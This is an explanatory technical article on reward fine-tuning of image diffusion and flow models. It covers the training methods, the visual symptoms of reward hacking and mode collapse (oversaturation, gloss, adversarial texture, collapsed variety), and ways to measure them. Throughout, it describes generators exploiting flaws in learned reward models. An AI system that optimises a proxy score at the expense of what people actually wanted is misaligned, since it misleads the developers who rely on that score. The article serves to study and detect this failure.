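# Reward Hacking and Mode Collapse in Image Generators Trained on Reward Gradients

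## How is an image generator trained on reward gradients?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers pretrain it on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so it produces pictures like the ones in the collection, both good and bad. Most users want only attractive pictures that follow the prompt, and reward fine-tuning is one way to get them. A second network, the reward model, scores each generated picture as a stand-in for human judgement, and further training changes the generator's weights to raise the score. If the reward model is differentiable, developers can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel would affect the score, and from that how a tiny change in any of the generator's weights would affect it. The derivatives of the score with respect to the weights make up the direct reward gradient. Training on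 this gradient raises the score quickly, but past some point it also makes the pictures worse.

### The sampling chain

Many of these generators are diffusion models. In pretraining, the network receives real images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes some of the predicted noise at each of T steps until a clean image, x_0, remains. This sequence of steps is called the sampling chain.

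In DDIM, a common recipe for the steps, each one has two parts. The network's noise prediction ε first yields an estimate of the finished image,

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε) / α_t

where α_t and σ_t are fixed numbers for how much image and how much noise the mixture holds at step t. The step then puts a smaller dose of the same noise back, x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε, and the next step starts from there. DDIM adds no fresh randomness along the way, so the same prompt and the same starting noise always give the same picture. (Stable Diffusion, the open model behind much of the early work, does all this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.)

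Newer generators such as Flux are flow models. Their network predicts a velocity, the direction from image to noise, and sampling moves the opposite way in short straight steps. The difference from diffusion models hardly matters for reward training, because sampling in both is a long chain of differentiable operations. Both usually apply classifier-free guidance, which computes each prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

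### Where the scores come from

The oldest of the common reward models is the LAION aesthetic predictor. Schuhmann built it to pick good-looking images out of a web-scale dataset (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022). It was trained on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 ratings of logos, and ratings of 250,000 photographs from a photo contest site, all on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, to convert an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A linear formula then turns the embedding into a rating. Larger networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but the team kept the linear one because they thought its rankings looked best. The prompt is not an input, so an image of the wrong animal can still get a high rating.

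PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward take the prompt as well as the image. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected PickScore's training data through a web app where people typed a prompt, got two images, and chose one or declared a tie. PickScore is CLIP fine-tuned on 583,747 of these examples to give the preferred image the higher score. On held-out choices it matched the user 70.5% of the time, the best result in that test. Human annotators scored 68.0%, and the LAION predictor 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which is above 50% because ties earn half points.

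HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, who made 798,090 choices among images from nine generators and some real photographs. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts from real users and trained a scorer on top of BLIP, another network for images and text.

These datasets are ageing. *HPSv3* (2025) points out that the HPSv2 data include nothing from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and adds images from Flux and other newer models. The 2026 work on large generators still relies heavily on version 2.1 of HPSv2.

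### One training update

DRaFT, short for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, is the method that Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, by now a very old model. It maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

Here θ is the weights being trained, c is a prompt from the training set, x_T is the starting noise, and r is the reward model. The function "sample" is the whole chain from noise to finished image, and E is the average over prompts and noise. The formula has no term that keeps the generator close to its pretrained version (the base model) and no term that encourages variety.

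Backpropagation computes the gradient of J by working backwards from the score through every operation that led to it. This requires the intermediate results of every operation at every step of the chain. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 50-step chain needs about a terabyte of graphics memory. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only a few intermediate results and recomputing the others when the backward pass needs them. Training an adapter while leaving the base model's weights unchanged also reduces it.

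The usual adapter is LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W0. With the adapter, the layer computes

h = W0 x + B A x

Training leaves W0 frozen and changes only A and B, which are long, thin matrices with far fewer entries. If W0 is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries, while an A and B of rank 8 have 16,000 between them. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 800 thousand parameters, while the full model has 800 million. The adapter contributes nothing at the start, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model. The product BA holds everything the model learns after that, so multiplying it by a number below 1 at generation time (adapter scaling) weakens the fine-tuning.

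With these pieces, one DRaFT update goes as follows.

1. Draw a prompt c and starting noise x_T. The small experiments used batches of 4, the large ones 16.
2. Run the full sampling chain, 50 DDIM steps with guidance. When K steps remain, declare the current noisy image a constant. This is a "stop-gradient": backpropagation will go no further back than this point.
3. Finish the chain, decode the result into pixels, and compute the score r(x_0, c).
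4. Backpropagate from the score to the pixels, through the decoder, and through the last K steps into A and B. Call the resulting gradient g.
5. Move the adapter weights a small distance along the gradient, θ ← θ + ηg, where η is the learning rate.

The last line of the paper's printed algorithm has a minus sign, which would lower the reward. It should be a plus sign, because the paper's text specifies gradient ascent. Prabhudesai and colleagues get the same effect by using gradient descent on the negative of the reward.

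The simplest case, K = 1, can go on one line. The last step computes x_0 = (x_1 − σ_1 ε_θ(x_1, c)) / α_1, and the stop-gradient makes x_1 a constant, so

g = −(σ_1/α_1) · (∂r/∂x_0) · (∂ε_θ/∂θ)

The middle factor is the direction in which a change to the image raises the score fastest. The update shifts the weights so that the final denoising step moves the image in that direction. A larger K adds terms, each containing the product of the derivatives of all the later steps, and this product can explode.

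Backpropagating through only the last of 50 sampling steps scored higher than backpropagating through all of them. Clark and colleagues started from 0.2695 on the HPSv2 benchmark and reached 0.3033 with all 50 steps, 0.3431 with the last 10 (K = 10), 0.3500 with K = 5 and 0.3467 with K = 1. Their most efficient version, DRaFT-LV, reached 0.3536. It also uses only the last step, but repeats it by adding fresh noise to the finished image and denoising it again, then sums the gradients.

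Part of the explanation is that the same adapter is used at every step of the chain, so a change made to improve step 50 also alters steps 1 to 49. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the adapter on only for the end of the chain. It had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps for the images to change much, although training had sent gradients through far fewer steps.

### Variants, old and new

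ReFL, the method Xu and colleagues built around ImageReward, stops the denoising chain at a random late step and scores an estimate of the finished image made in a single jump from there. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, completes the chain and backpropagates through a random number of steps. DRTune, which Wu, Hao and colleagues presented in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), treats the denoiser's input as a constant at every step. This eliminates the exploding products and makes it practical to train a few evenly spaced steps, including early ones.

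Early denoising steps matter because they settle the layout of a picture. The DRTune paper demonstrates this with a reward for mirror symmetry, which late steps cannot produce. After two hours of training, DRTune reached 0.055 on an asymmetry measure where lower is better, while ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp finished between 0.72 and 0.79 with the same computing budget.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that it is still common practice to send the gradient back through only the last few, low-noise steps. Some methods from 2026 carry it to the early steps of large flow models. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates an image with the full chain, picks two random moments in it, and sends the gradient back through two long jumps, one from the first moment to the second and one from the second to the finished picture. In 300 iterations on Flux, this raised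 the HPSv2.1 score from 0.308 to 0.409. Five scores from reward models not used in training also rose, as did GenEval, which automatically checks that the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place (from 0.654 to 0.742). LeapAlign trains all of Flux's weights, so there is no adapter to scale down afterwards.

*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowBP, which stores a complete sampling run without derivatives and then recomputes only selected steps with them. Versions of FlowBP beat LeapAlign on most measures across three flow models, including the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2-Klein.

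Both methods cap the reward, so an image stops contributing to training once its score passes a threshold. Liang and colleagues present the cap as a guard against exploiting the reward model, but they set it at 0.55 and the average score ended near 0.41, so it can rarely have taken effect.

### Three ways to go wrong

A higher score sometimes reflects a better image. If the base model draws a slightly blurred fox and the tuned model draws the same fox in sharp focus, the score goes up, and anyone comparing the two would agree that the second image is better. In a real example from Clark and colleagues, the base model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" faithfully less than half the time, while a model they tuned on a mix of three rewards did so almost always.

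Suppose the tuned model draws the fox in neon orange against a purple sunset, and the score rises again, although most people preferred the plain image. This is reward hacking: the reward model's score rises without a matching gain in what people wanted, or even with a loss. *GARDO* (2025) attributes it to reward models being imperfect proxies for human preference, with flaws that a generator can exploit during training. Some of these flaws are visible before training starts. For example, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scores the prettier image above the one that fits the prompt.

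Whether a change in the images is a defect can depend on the prompt. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the images generally became more colourful and less photorealistic, which may suit a poster but is a defect if the prompt asks for a photograph.

Over-optimisation means training on a reward past the point where further score gains make the images worse. In a brief experiment, Clark and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity between prompt and picture as the reward. The CLIP scores improved, but after many steps the image quality degraded. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking can also set in very early in training with verifiable rewards, such as GenEval's check for the requested objects.

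The third failure is mode collapse, a loss of variety in which different starting noise, or even different prompts, give nearly the same image. It is noticeable only across several pictures. For example, a tuned model prompted for a fox twenty times, with different starting noise each time, returns the same fox every time. Each picture is good and may deserve its score. The reward models above score one picture at a time, so twenty copies get the same average score as twenty different foxes of equal quality.

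Some sources, including Clark and colleagues and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), call collapse an instance of reward hacking. The two are worth distinguishing because a model can produce varied pictures that share a gaudy style, or a collapsed set of pictures that people like. They can also occur together. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the whole chain, the model was producing the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. It had therefore lost prompt fidelity, the match between a picture and what the prompt asks for.

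## What do the images look like when training goes too far?

The failures in the images depend mostly on the reward. Clark and colleagues ran DRaFT on about ten rewards with the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got quite different failures. That model dates from 2022, but most of the symptoms also appear in newer generators. The newer evidence on collapse is harder to interpret.

### Collapse

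The simplest experiment used the LAION aesthetic predictor and 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. A run of this size takes 2,000 updates of four images each, about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips. At first the animals looked better than the base model's, but then the pictures grew more alike until the model was producing very similar images that all scored highly. Clark and colleagues compared several training methods, including ReFL, and describe the collapse as common to them. The predictor ignores the prompt, so a picture of a wolf loses no points for having the same lighting and background as the best-scoring picture of a heron.

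They tried two ways of preventing it. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training so that the predictor changes a little from one update to the next. The images collapsed even with 95% of the units switched off. The other was an extra reward for differences between images in the same batch. With a large weight, this reward made the images differ, but the aesthetic score fell and the pictures became overly stylised.

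Later work has run into the same problem. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) compares several methods on the LAION predictor, and it takes its sample images for DRaFT and DDPO from each method's last checkpoint before significant collapse. DDPO is a policy-gradient method, which uses only the reward's scores to make high-scoring samples more likely and never differentiates the reward, so collapse is not limited to training on direct reward gradients.

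Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, named the broader pattern Preference Mode Collapse, in which a model trained on human-preference scores settles on a narrow range of high-scoring images. When they trained Flux on HPSv2.1, its pictures became overexposed and a single style dominated. Portrait prompts that specified different people produced nearly the same face, and prompts for "low key" or "black and white" pictures produced the same lighting as other prompts.

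Those examples come mostly from two policy-gradient methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. On the team's own benchmark, DivGenBench, the average similarity between generated faces (1 means identical) was 0.280 for untuned Flux, 0.348 after DanceGRPO and 0.391 after Flow-GRPO. The one direct-gradient baseline, SRPO, scored 0.259, so its faces were slightly more varied than Flux's. Its images also varied more than Flux's in style and layout, and varied less only in brightness, contrast and saturation.

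This comparison leaves open whether plain direct gradients would preserve more of Flux's diversity if the model were trained as hard on the reward. SRPO trained for 20 steps while the other two trained for 300, and it uses a modified version of the reward. Its HPSv2.1 score also ended at 0.296, below the 0.310 of untuned Flux, so it was not pushed too far on that score. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reached 0.361 and 0.367.

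Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 don't settle the question either, because all their metrics score each image separately, so a collapsed model could do well on them. The best evidence of near-identical images under direct gradients still comes from Stable Diffusion trained on the aesthetic predictor. A milder loss of variety occurs with the preference models. Clark and colleagues published unselected samples from models that had overfitted to HPSv2 and PickScore, and noted that both had lost diversity and photorealism.

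### Colour and gloss

Clark and colleagues trained separate models on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 with the same animal prompts. From the same starting noise, the three rewards produced clearly different pictures, and HPSv2 pushed towards colourful, less photographic images. The reward models also behaved differently on photographs and paintings, so the team trained two versions of each model.

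A model trained on HPSv2 with only those 45 animal prompts applied the learned style to other subjects as well. This is useful if the style is welcome, but changing the subject of the prompt won't remove an unwanted one.

Newer generators show much the same thing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that each reward model has its own colour bias: reddish tones for HPSv2, purple for PickScore and overexposed regions for ImageReward. They state this in their introduction without measuring it, so it is best taken as practitioners' experience. They also ran a human evaluation, for which they trained Flux on HPSv2.1 with several methods and generated images for 500 prompts, with five trained annotators judging the images for each prompt. The realism criteria covered oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, abnormal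 highlights along the edges of objects, and overly simple textures.

Annotators rated 8.2% of untuned Flux's images "excellent" for realism, but only 5.5% after ReFL. The "excellent" rate for aesthetics also fell, from 9.8% to 6.6%. People could see the damage even though ReFL had raised the HPSv2.1 score only from 0.289 to 0.298, while the DRaFT experiments raised the same kind of score far more.

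DRaFT-LV did not show the same drop. Its realism rate was 8.3% and its aesthetics rate 9.7%, practically the same as Flux's. Shen and colleagues write that the methods which optimise the reward directly fell below the base model on realism, but their own figures support this for ReFL and not for DRaFT-LV. (They wrote their own implementations of both methods, so small differences may not mean much.)

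Gloss also appears in the policy-gradient results. DanceGRPO's images in the same study had excessive shine and bright outlines around objects, and Chen and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 as leading to overly smooth, glossy pictures. Since two quite different training methods produce a similar gloss, the reward model is a more likely cause than either method.

A rising reward score can also hide a decline in image quality. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) describes a DRaFT-LV run trained on HPSv2.1 in which the HPSv2.1 score rose while the scores from other reward models fell and the images visibly got worse.

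### Texture and adversarial patterns

Some of the most revealing failures came from rewards that nobody would use in a product. One of them measures how well an image survives JPEG compression:

r(x_0) = −‖x_0 − d(c(x_0))‖²

Clark and colleagues trained a generator on a reward based on JPEG compression. Each image is compressed by a fixed factor of four and then decompressed, and the reward is the negative squared difference between the original and the copy, so it is highest when compression loses nothing. JPEG software is not normally differentiable, so they rewrote the algorithm to allow gradients to pass through it. Training on this reward gave simple pictures with plain, evenly coloured backgrounds.

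They then reversed the sign, so that the reward went up when compression did more damage. At first the images filled with fine detail in both the foreground and background. With further training, strong high-frequency texture (rapid variation from pixel to pixel) took over and the subject began to dissolve. In one example an octopus had more than eight arms. The paper does not explain the arms, but extra limbs add edges, which are hard to compress.

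Another reward compared each image with copies of itself rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and increased with the squared difference between them. The images became stylised and black-and-white, which makes sense because no two pixels differ more than a black one and a white one.

The reward in the next experiment was a trained network. ResNet-50 is an image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection to name the main object in a picture. Clark and colleagues prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded it for images that ResNet-50 classified as a cat:

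r(x_0) = log p("cat" | x_0)

where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. One might expect the generator to start drawing cats. Instead, it mostly kept the shape of the prompted animal and covered it in cat-like texture. The images are adversarial examples, inputs that lead a classifier to an answer a person would call wrong. Earlier research had already found that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and these pictures display that bias plainly.

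These rewards are informative because they are easy to understand. If training on HPSv2 turns a fox orange, it is hard to know whether the people whose choices trained the network liked orange foxes or the network has a quirk that none of them shared. The JPEG formula contains no human taste and no training data, so a badly trained reward model cannot be the explanation. The formula gives its highest scores to something like random static. Training moved the pictures in that direction, and nothing in the objective preserved the number of arms.

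ResNet-50 is more like the preference models because it is a trained network, and researchers already knew about its bias. Fine-tuning a generator against it made that bias visible in the images. The stripes or colour casts of an over-trained generator are therefore reasonable clues about the preference model that scored it, but weaker ones, because nobody has a comparable independent account of what HPSv2 responds to.

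Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that such clues are quite consistent. They trained an adapter on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, a fast model that generated images in four steps here, and sent gradients through the last two steps. They used four reward models, each of which damaged the images in its own way. These were plain CLIP similarity, HPS, ICT (which scores how fully the image represents the prompt) and HP (a newer human-preference model).

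- CLIP led to pixelated texture and lost detail, so that images looked blurred.
- HPS led to severe oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.
- HP led to artifacts along edges and oversaturated colour transitions.
- ICT did the least damage, with overly smooth transitions and a loss of depth.

Human experts labelled the failures, and each reward's failures looked much the same across training setups. When the team trained on all four rewards together, the HPS symptoms appeared by step 200. After the team removed HPS and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the CLIP symptoms appeared at step 600.

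Flux can also produce adversarial-looking texture, so the problem is not confined to old models or toy rewards. When Shen and colleagues added style words to the reward model's prompt, the word "Cyberpunk" led to grid-like artifacts. They attribute this to the word being rare in the reward model's training data. In policy-gradient work, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic, artifact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards.

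### Prompt fidelity

An over-trained model can produce polished images that don't match the prompt. In their largest run, Clark and colleagues trained on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and the images became more detailed and stylised, sometimes even when the prompt called for a simple drawing. They call this over-generalisation. Detail presumably raised the score on most training prompts, so the model added it to nearly everything.

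Chen and colleagues report a very similar case with Flux. An image for a prompt in a minimalist style came out oily and over-rendered. HPSv2.1 scored it highly, but a human evaluator marked it down. Adding "realistic" to the prompt used for scoring lowered the score.

Plain CLIP similarity rewards the match between picture and prompt, but the DRaFT run trained on it still ended in worse images. Ba and colleagues measured the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 7.27% and ICT 6.16%, while HPS had fallen 2.78% and HP 4.38%. At step 200 the declines in HPS and HP were still below 0.1%, so a team that stopped checking then would have seen only the gains.

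Reward training does not always reduce fidelity. The best counterexample is the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which appears in both of the relevant DRaFT experiments. When CLIP similarity was the only reward, image quality declined. With a mix of three rewards, the tuned model drew the scene far more reliably than the base model. Clark and colleagues attribute the improvement to PickScore and HPSv2, which both compare an embedding of the prompt with an embedding of the image. The people whose choices were used to train HPSv2 were also told to consider the prompt. This is only one prompt on one old model, but it shows that a preference reward can improve fidelity and style in the same run.

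Training on reward gradients can either lower or raise Flux's GenEval score. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the score fell from 0.678 to 0.656 with ReFL and to 0.636 with DRaFT-LV. LeapAlign raised it using direct gradients and an HPSv2.1 reward.

Averages like these can miss the loss of particular subjects. Chen and colleagues found that SRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO all failed to draw some well-known characters, including Iron Man and Big Chungus, an internet meme of a very fat Bugs Bunny. SRPO had trained for only 20 steps, and its HPSv2.1 score had not risen. This suggests that forgetting can begin before the usual signs of over-optimisation appear, though a few examples can't establish how common it is.

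If training goes on long enough, even the reward's own score can fall. Ba and colleagues followed one prompt through a run in which experts saw HPS-type damage from step 200. Between steps 100 and 500, the CLIP similarity between the images and the prompt fell from 0.288 to 0.159, and the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224.

The table matches each symptom with its reward. All rows come from direct-gradient training except the one for Preference Mode Collapse, which is clearest in policy-gradient methods.

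| Symptom | Reward | Generator | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly the same picture for every animal | LAION aesthetic predictor | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Clark and colleagues |
| Strong colour, less photographic look | HPSv2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Clark and colleagues |
| Fewer images that people rate as realistic | HPSv2.1, with ReFL | Flux | Shen and colleagues |
| Overexposure, one style, recurring faces (Preference Mode Collapse) | HPSv2.1 | Flux | Chen and colleagues |
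| Oversaturation, vertical stripes | HPS | Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo | Ba and colleagues |
| Edge artifacts, oversaturated colour transitions | HP | Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo | Ba and colleagues |
| Overly smooth images without depth | ICT | Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo | Ba and colleagues |
| High-frequency texture, octopus with extra arms | JPEG incompressibility | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Clark and colleagues |
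| Cat-like texture on other animals | ResNet-50 "cat" probability | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Clark and colleagues |
| Detailed picture where the prompt asks for a simple one | PickScore, HPSv2 and aesthetic score combined | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Clark and colleagues |
| Falling image quality after long training | CLIP similarity | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Clark and colleagues |
| Pixelated, blurred texture | CLIP similarity | Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo | Ba and colleagues |

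## How can reward hacking be measured?

Researchers cannot tell from the training score alone whether a generator has found a flaw in that score. HPSv2, for example, may give 0.35 to both a better picture of a fox and a neon one. A test for reward hacking therefore needs evidence from something the generator was not trained to optimise.

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the training reward with grades from two outside judges during the same run. They converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a reward model and used that model to train a copy of the same generator with Flow-GRPO. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded images for 2,048 prompts on prompt alignment, visual quality, realism and detail. The training reward climbed from −0.94 to 5.06 and kept rising after the judges' grades had peaked. At around step 1,020, faces and objects had become visibly frontal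 and rigid, and invented detail was accumulating.

### Cross-reward evaluation

Cross-reward evaluation, an older check that takes less compute, scores the tuned model with a reward model it was not trained on. Clark and colleagues did this on the HPSv2 benchmark, which averages the score over animation, concept art, painting and photo prompts.

| Model | HPSv2 score | Gain over base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
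| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 | |
| DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2 | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2, with prompts from Pick-a-Pic | 0.3349 | 0.0654 |
| DRaFT-LV trained on PickScore | 0.2870 | 0.0175 |

PickScore and HPSv2 are both proxies for human preferences. If the whole gain in HPSv2 score came from images that people like more, training on PickScore should produce a good part of it, but it produced only about a fifth. Changing the prompts had a much smaller effect, since the model trained on HPSv2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts kept 78% of the gain. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the scorer.

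The other four fifths is not necessarily reward hacking. The two reward models learned from different people's choices, so some of the gap may be a real difference in taste. Clark and colleagues say the tuning transfers "fairly well" across rewards. But the size of the HPSv2 gain is suspicious. SDXL Base 0.9, a much larger and newer generator, scored 0.2773 on the same benchmark. Training on HPSv2 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score by about eleven times the difference between the original model and SDXL, and it is hard to believe that picture quality improved by that much.

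A more direct test reverses the roles, training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore. Clark and colleagues used it as an approximate measure of over-optimisation when they compared remedies. The test is limited because both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, OpenCLIP-H. If that network discards some detail of an image, such as the number of fingers on a hand, neither scorer can easily recover it. A pixel pattern that wrongly raises one score may well raise the other. So agreement from PickScore is weaker evidence of a real gain than agreement from an unrelated model. Kim and Sim make the general point that outside scorers are informative only if their weaknesses differ from those of the training reward.

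Preference models alone can fail to reveal a loss of prompt fidelity. When Chen and colleagues trained Flux on HPSv2.1 with DanceGRPO, the HPSv2.1 score rose well above the base model's, while PickScore (0.240 to 0.241) and ImageReward (1.670 to 1.664) hardly moved. GenEval, which automatically checks whether images contain the right objects, fell from 0.663 to 0.522. Flow-GRPO lowered GenEval to 0.517, while ImageReward rose to 1.703.

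*DiT-Reward* offers some evidence that a reward model's backbone, the pretrained network it is built on, shapes the flaws in the generated images. Yang and colleagues compared their diffusion-based reward model with HPSv3, which learned from the same preference data but is built on a vision-language model. Training a generator on HPSv3 tended to exaggerate saturation and contrast, while training on the diffusion-based reward gave muted colours, stray faces and weaker prompt fidelity. Both runs ended in rigid, frontal subjects, so changing the backbone does not remove every flaw.

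The outside judges also gave conflicting results on whether training on HPSv3 improved the generator. GPT-5 gave the HPSv3-trained model an average score of 7.18 over 18 checkpoints, below the untuned generator's 7.29, while Gemini-3-Flash gave it an average of 6.61, above the untuned generator's 6.53.

Whole classes of scoring model can miss the same flaws. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes policy-gradient training of Janus-Pro, a different kind of image generator, on a preference reward, an object detector and a prompt-matching model. Training on each reward mostly improved measures of the same kind and worsened others. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under every reward, and existing reward models often failed to give such images lower scores.

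Reward hacking can even raise a score that was not used in training. *GDRO* (2026) used UnifiedReward, which scores prompt alignment, coherence and style separately, to evaluate generators trained with Flow-GRPO. On the GenEval task, the alignment score rose along with the GenEval reward while overall image quality fell. The paper's corrected score for that task therefore averages only coherence and style.

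Drift in style is hard to judge from a single image, because the base model might also have drawn a photorealistic fox. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a detector that identifies drift towards photorealism more reliably by comparing the tuned model's image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt. A second detector looks for unrequested garbled text, which it can find without a reference image. The team uses both detectors as training rewards, so the generator can learn to exploit them too, and measuring reward hacking then requires a new check outside the reward.

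### Measuring variety

Mode collapse needs a different kind of test, done on a set of images that is often compared with a second set from the base model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts, using the same random seeds for every model. Inception, an old image classifier, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, so a set of images becomes a cloud of points. Several statistics can compare the two clouds.

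The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term of the FID grows as the centres of the clouds move apart, and the second grows as their shapes become more different. The FID is 0 when the clouds are identical.

Recall measures coverage. A sphere around each of the tuned model's images extends to that image's tenth-nearest neighbour in the same set. Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. It is close to 1 if the tuned model still covers everything the base model could produce, and close to 0 if its images have bunched together somewhere else.

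Jena and colleagues add the spectral covariance distance, which looks only at spread. The eigenvalues λ of a covariance matrix are the variances of the cloud along its main axes. Sort them by size for both clouds and add up the squared differences:

SCD = Σᵢ (λ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − λ₂⁽ⁱ⁾)²

FID and SCD can disagree, as an example with two numbers per image instead of 2,048 shows. Suppose the base model's images have variances of 4 and 1 along the two axes, and reward training shrinks these to 1 and 0.25 without moving the mean. The SCD is (4 − 1)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 9.56. The FID is only 1.25, because with matching axes its second term is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation, (2 − 1)² + (1 − 0.5)². If training instead leaves the variances at 4 and 1 but moves the mean by 3, the FID is 9 and the SCD is 0.

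The shrunken cloud shows mode collapse, since its images are twice as close to their average as before. In the shifted cloud, every fox may have become more colourful, but the foxes differ from one another as much as before. FID rates the shifted cloud as worse, which is the wrong order for detecting collapse. Reward training is meant to move the mean, so measuring FID against the base model penalises the intended effect. Recall has the same problem, because a cloud that has moved far enough no longer covers the old one.

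The spectral distance has blind spots of its own. It is symmetrical, so a model whose variances grew from (1, 0.25) to (4, 1) would also get 9.56, and the number alone can't tell collapse from added variety. Large variances also dominate it. In the example, the first axis contributes 9 of the 9.56, although both axes lost three quarters of their variance. Jena and colleagues define a logarithmic version that compares ratios and so treats the two axes equally. Their sample of 2,000 images is also small for estimating a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, so comparisons between models measured in the same way are safer than the absolute values. (They plot these measures against the reward to compare remedies.)

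The Vendi Score needs no base model. It compares every pair of images in a set and returns roughly the number of distinct images. Eight identical images score 1, eight completely different ones score 8, and two groups of four identical images score 2. *FlowCPO* (2026) computed it over eight images per prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On the GenEval and PickScore tasks, the pretrained model's images were more varied than those of any tuned model. Raising classifier-free guidance from 1.0 to 4.5 also increased the quality score and reduced the Vendi Score. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same guidance for every model, since otherwise a loss of variety caused by guidance may be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

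Another option is DreamSim, a network fine-tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) includes it as a measure of pairwise dissimilarity.

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena et al., 2025) compared the Vendi Score with people's judgments of diversity in sets of images from five generators. When computed on features from a suitable network, the score agreed with people about 65% of the time, and 80% when the two generators being compared differed more. It can detect severe collapse but is poor at distinguishing models with similar diversity.

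### DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues' DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions, and each dimension has its own metric.

- Identity prompts request portraits by age, ethnicity, gender and facial feature. A face-recognition network compares all pairs of generated faces, and the score is their average similarity, so lower is better.
- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles. The metric finds the closest real painting to each generated one, estimates how much of a large collection the model could reach, and divides by the same estimate for real paintings.
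- Layout prompts ask for two to five of some object. A detector draws a box around each object, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap of the boxes between images for the same prompt.
- Tone prompts specify saturation, contrast or brightness. The metric adds up the standard deviations of all three across the images.

The table gives the scores for Flux and for three training methods, first with HPSv2.1 as the reward and then with CLIP similarity added.

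| Model | Reward | Identity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux, untuned | none | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
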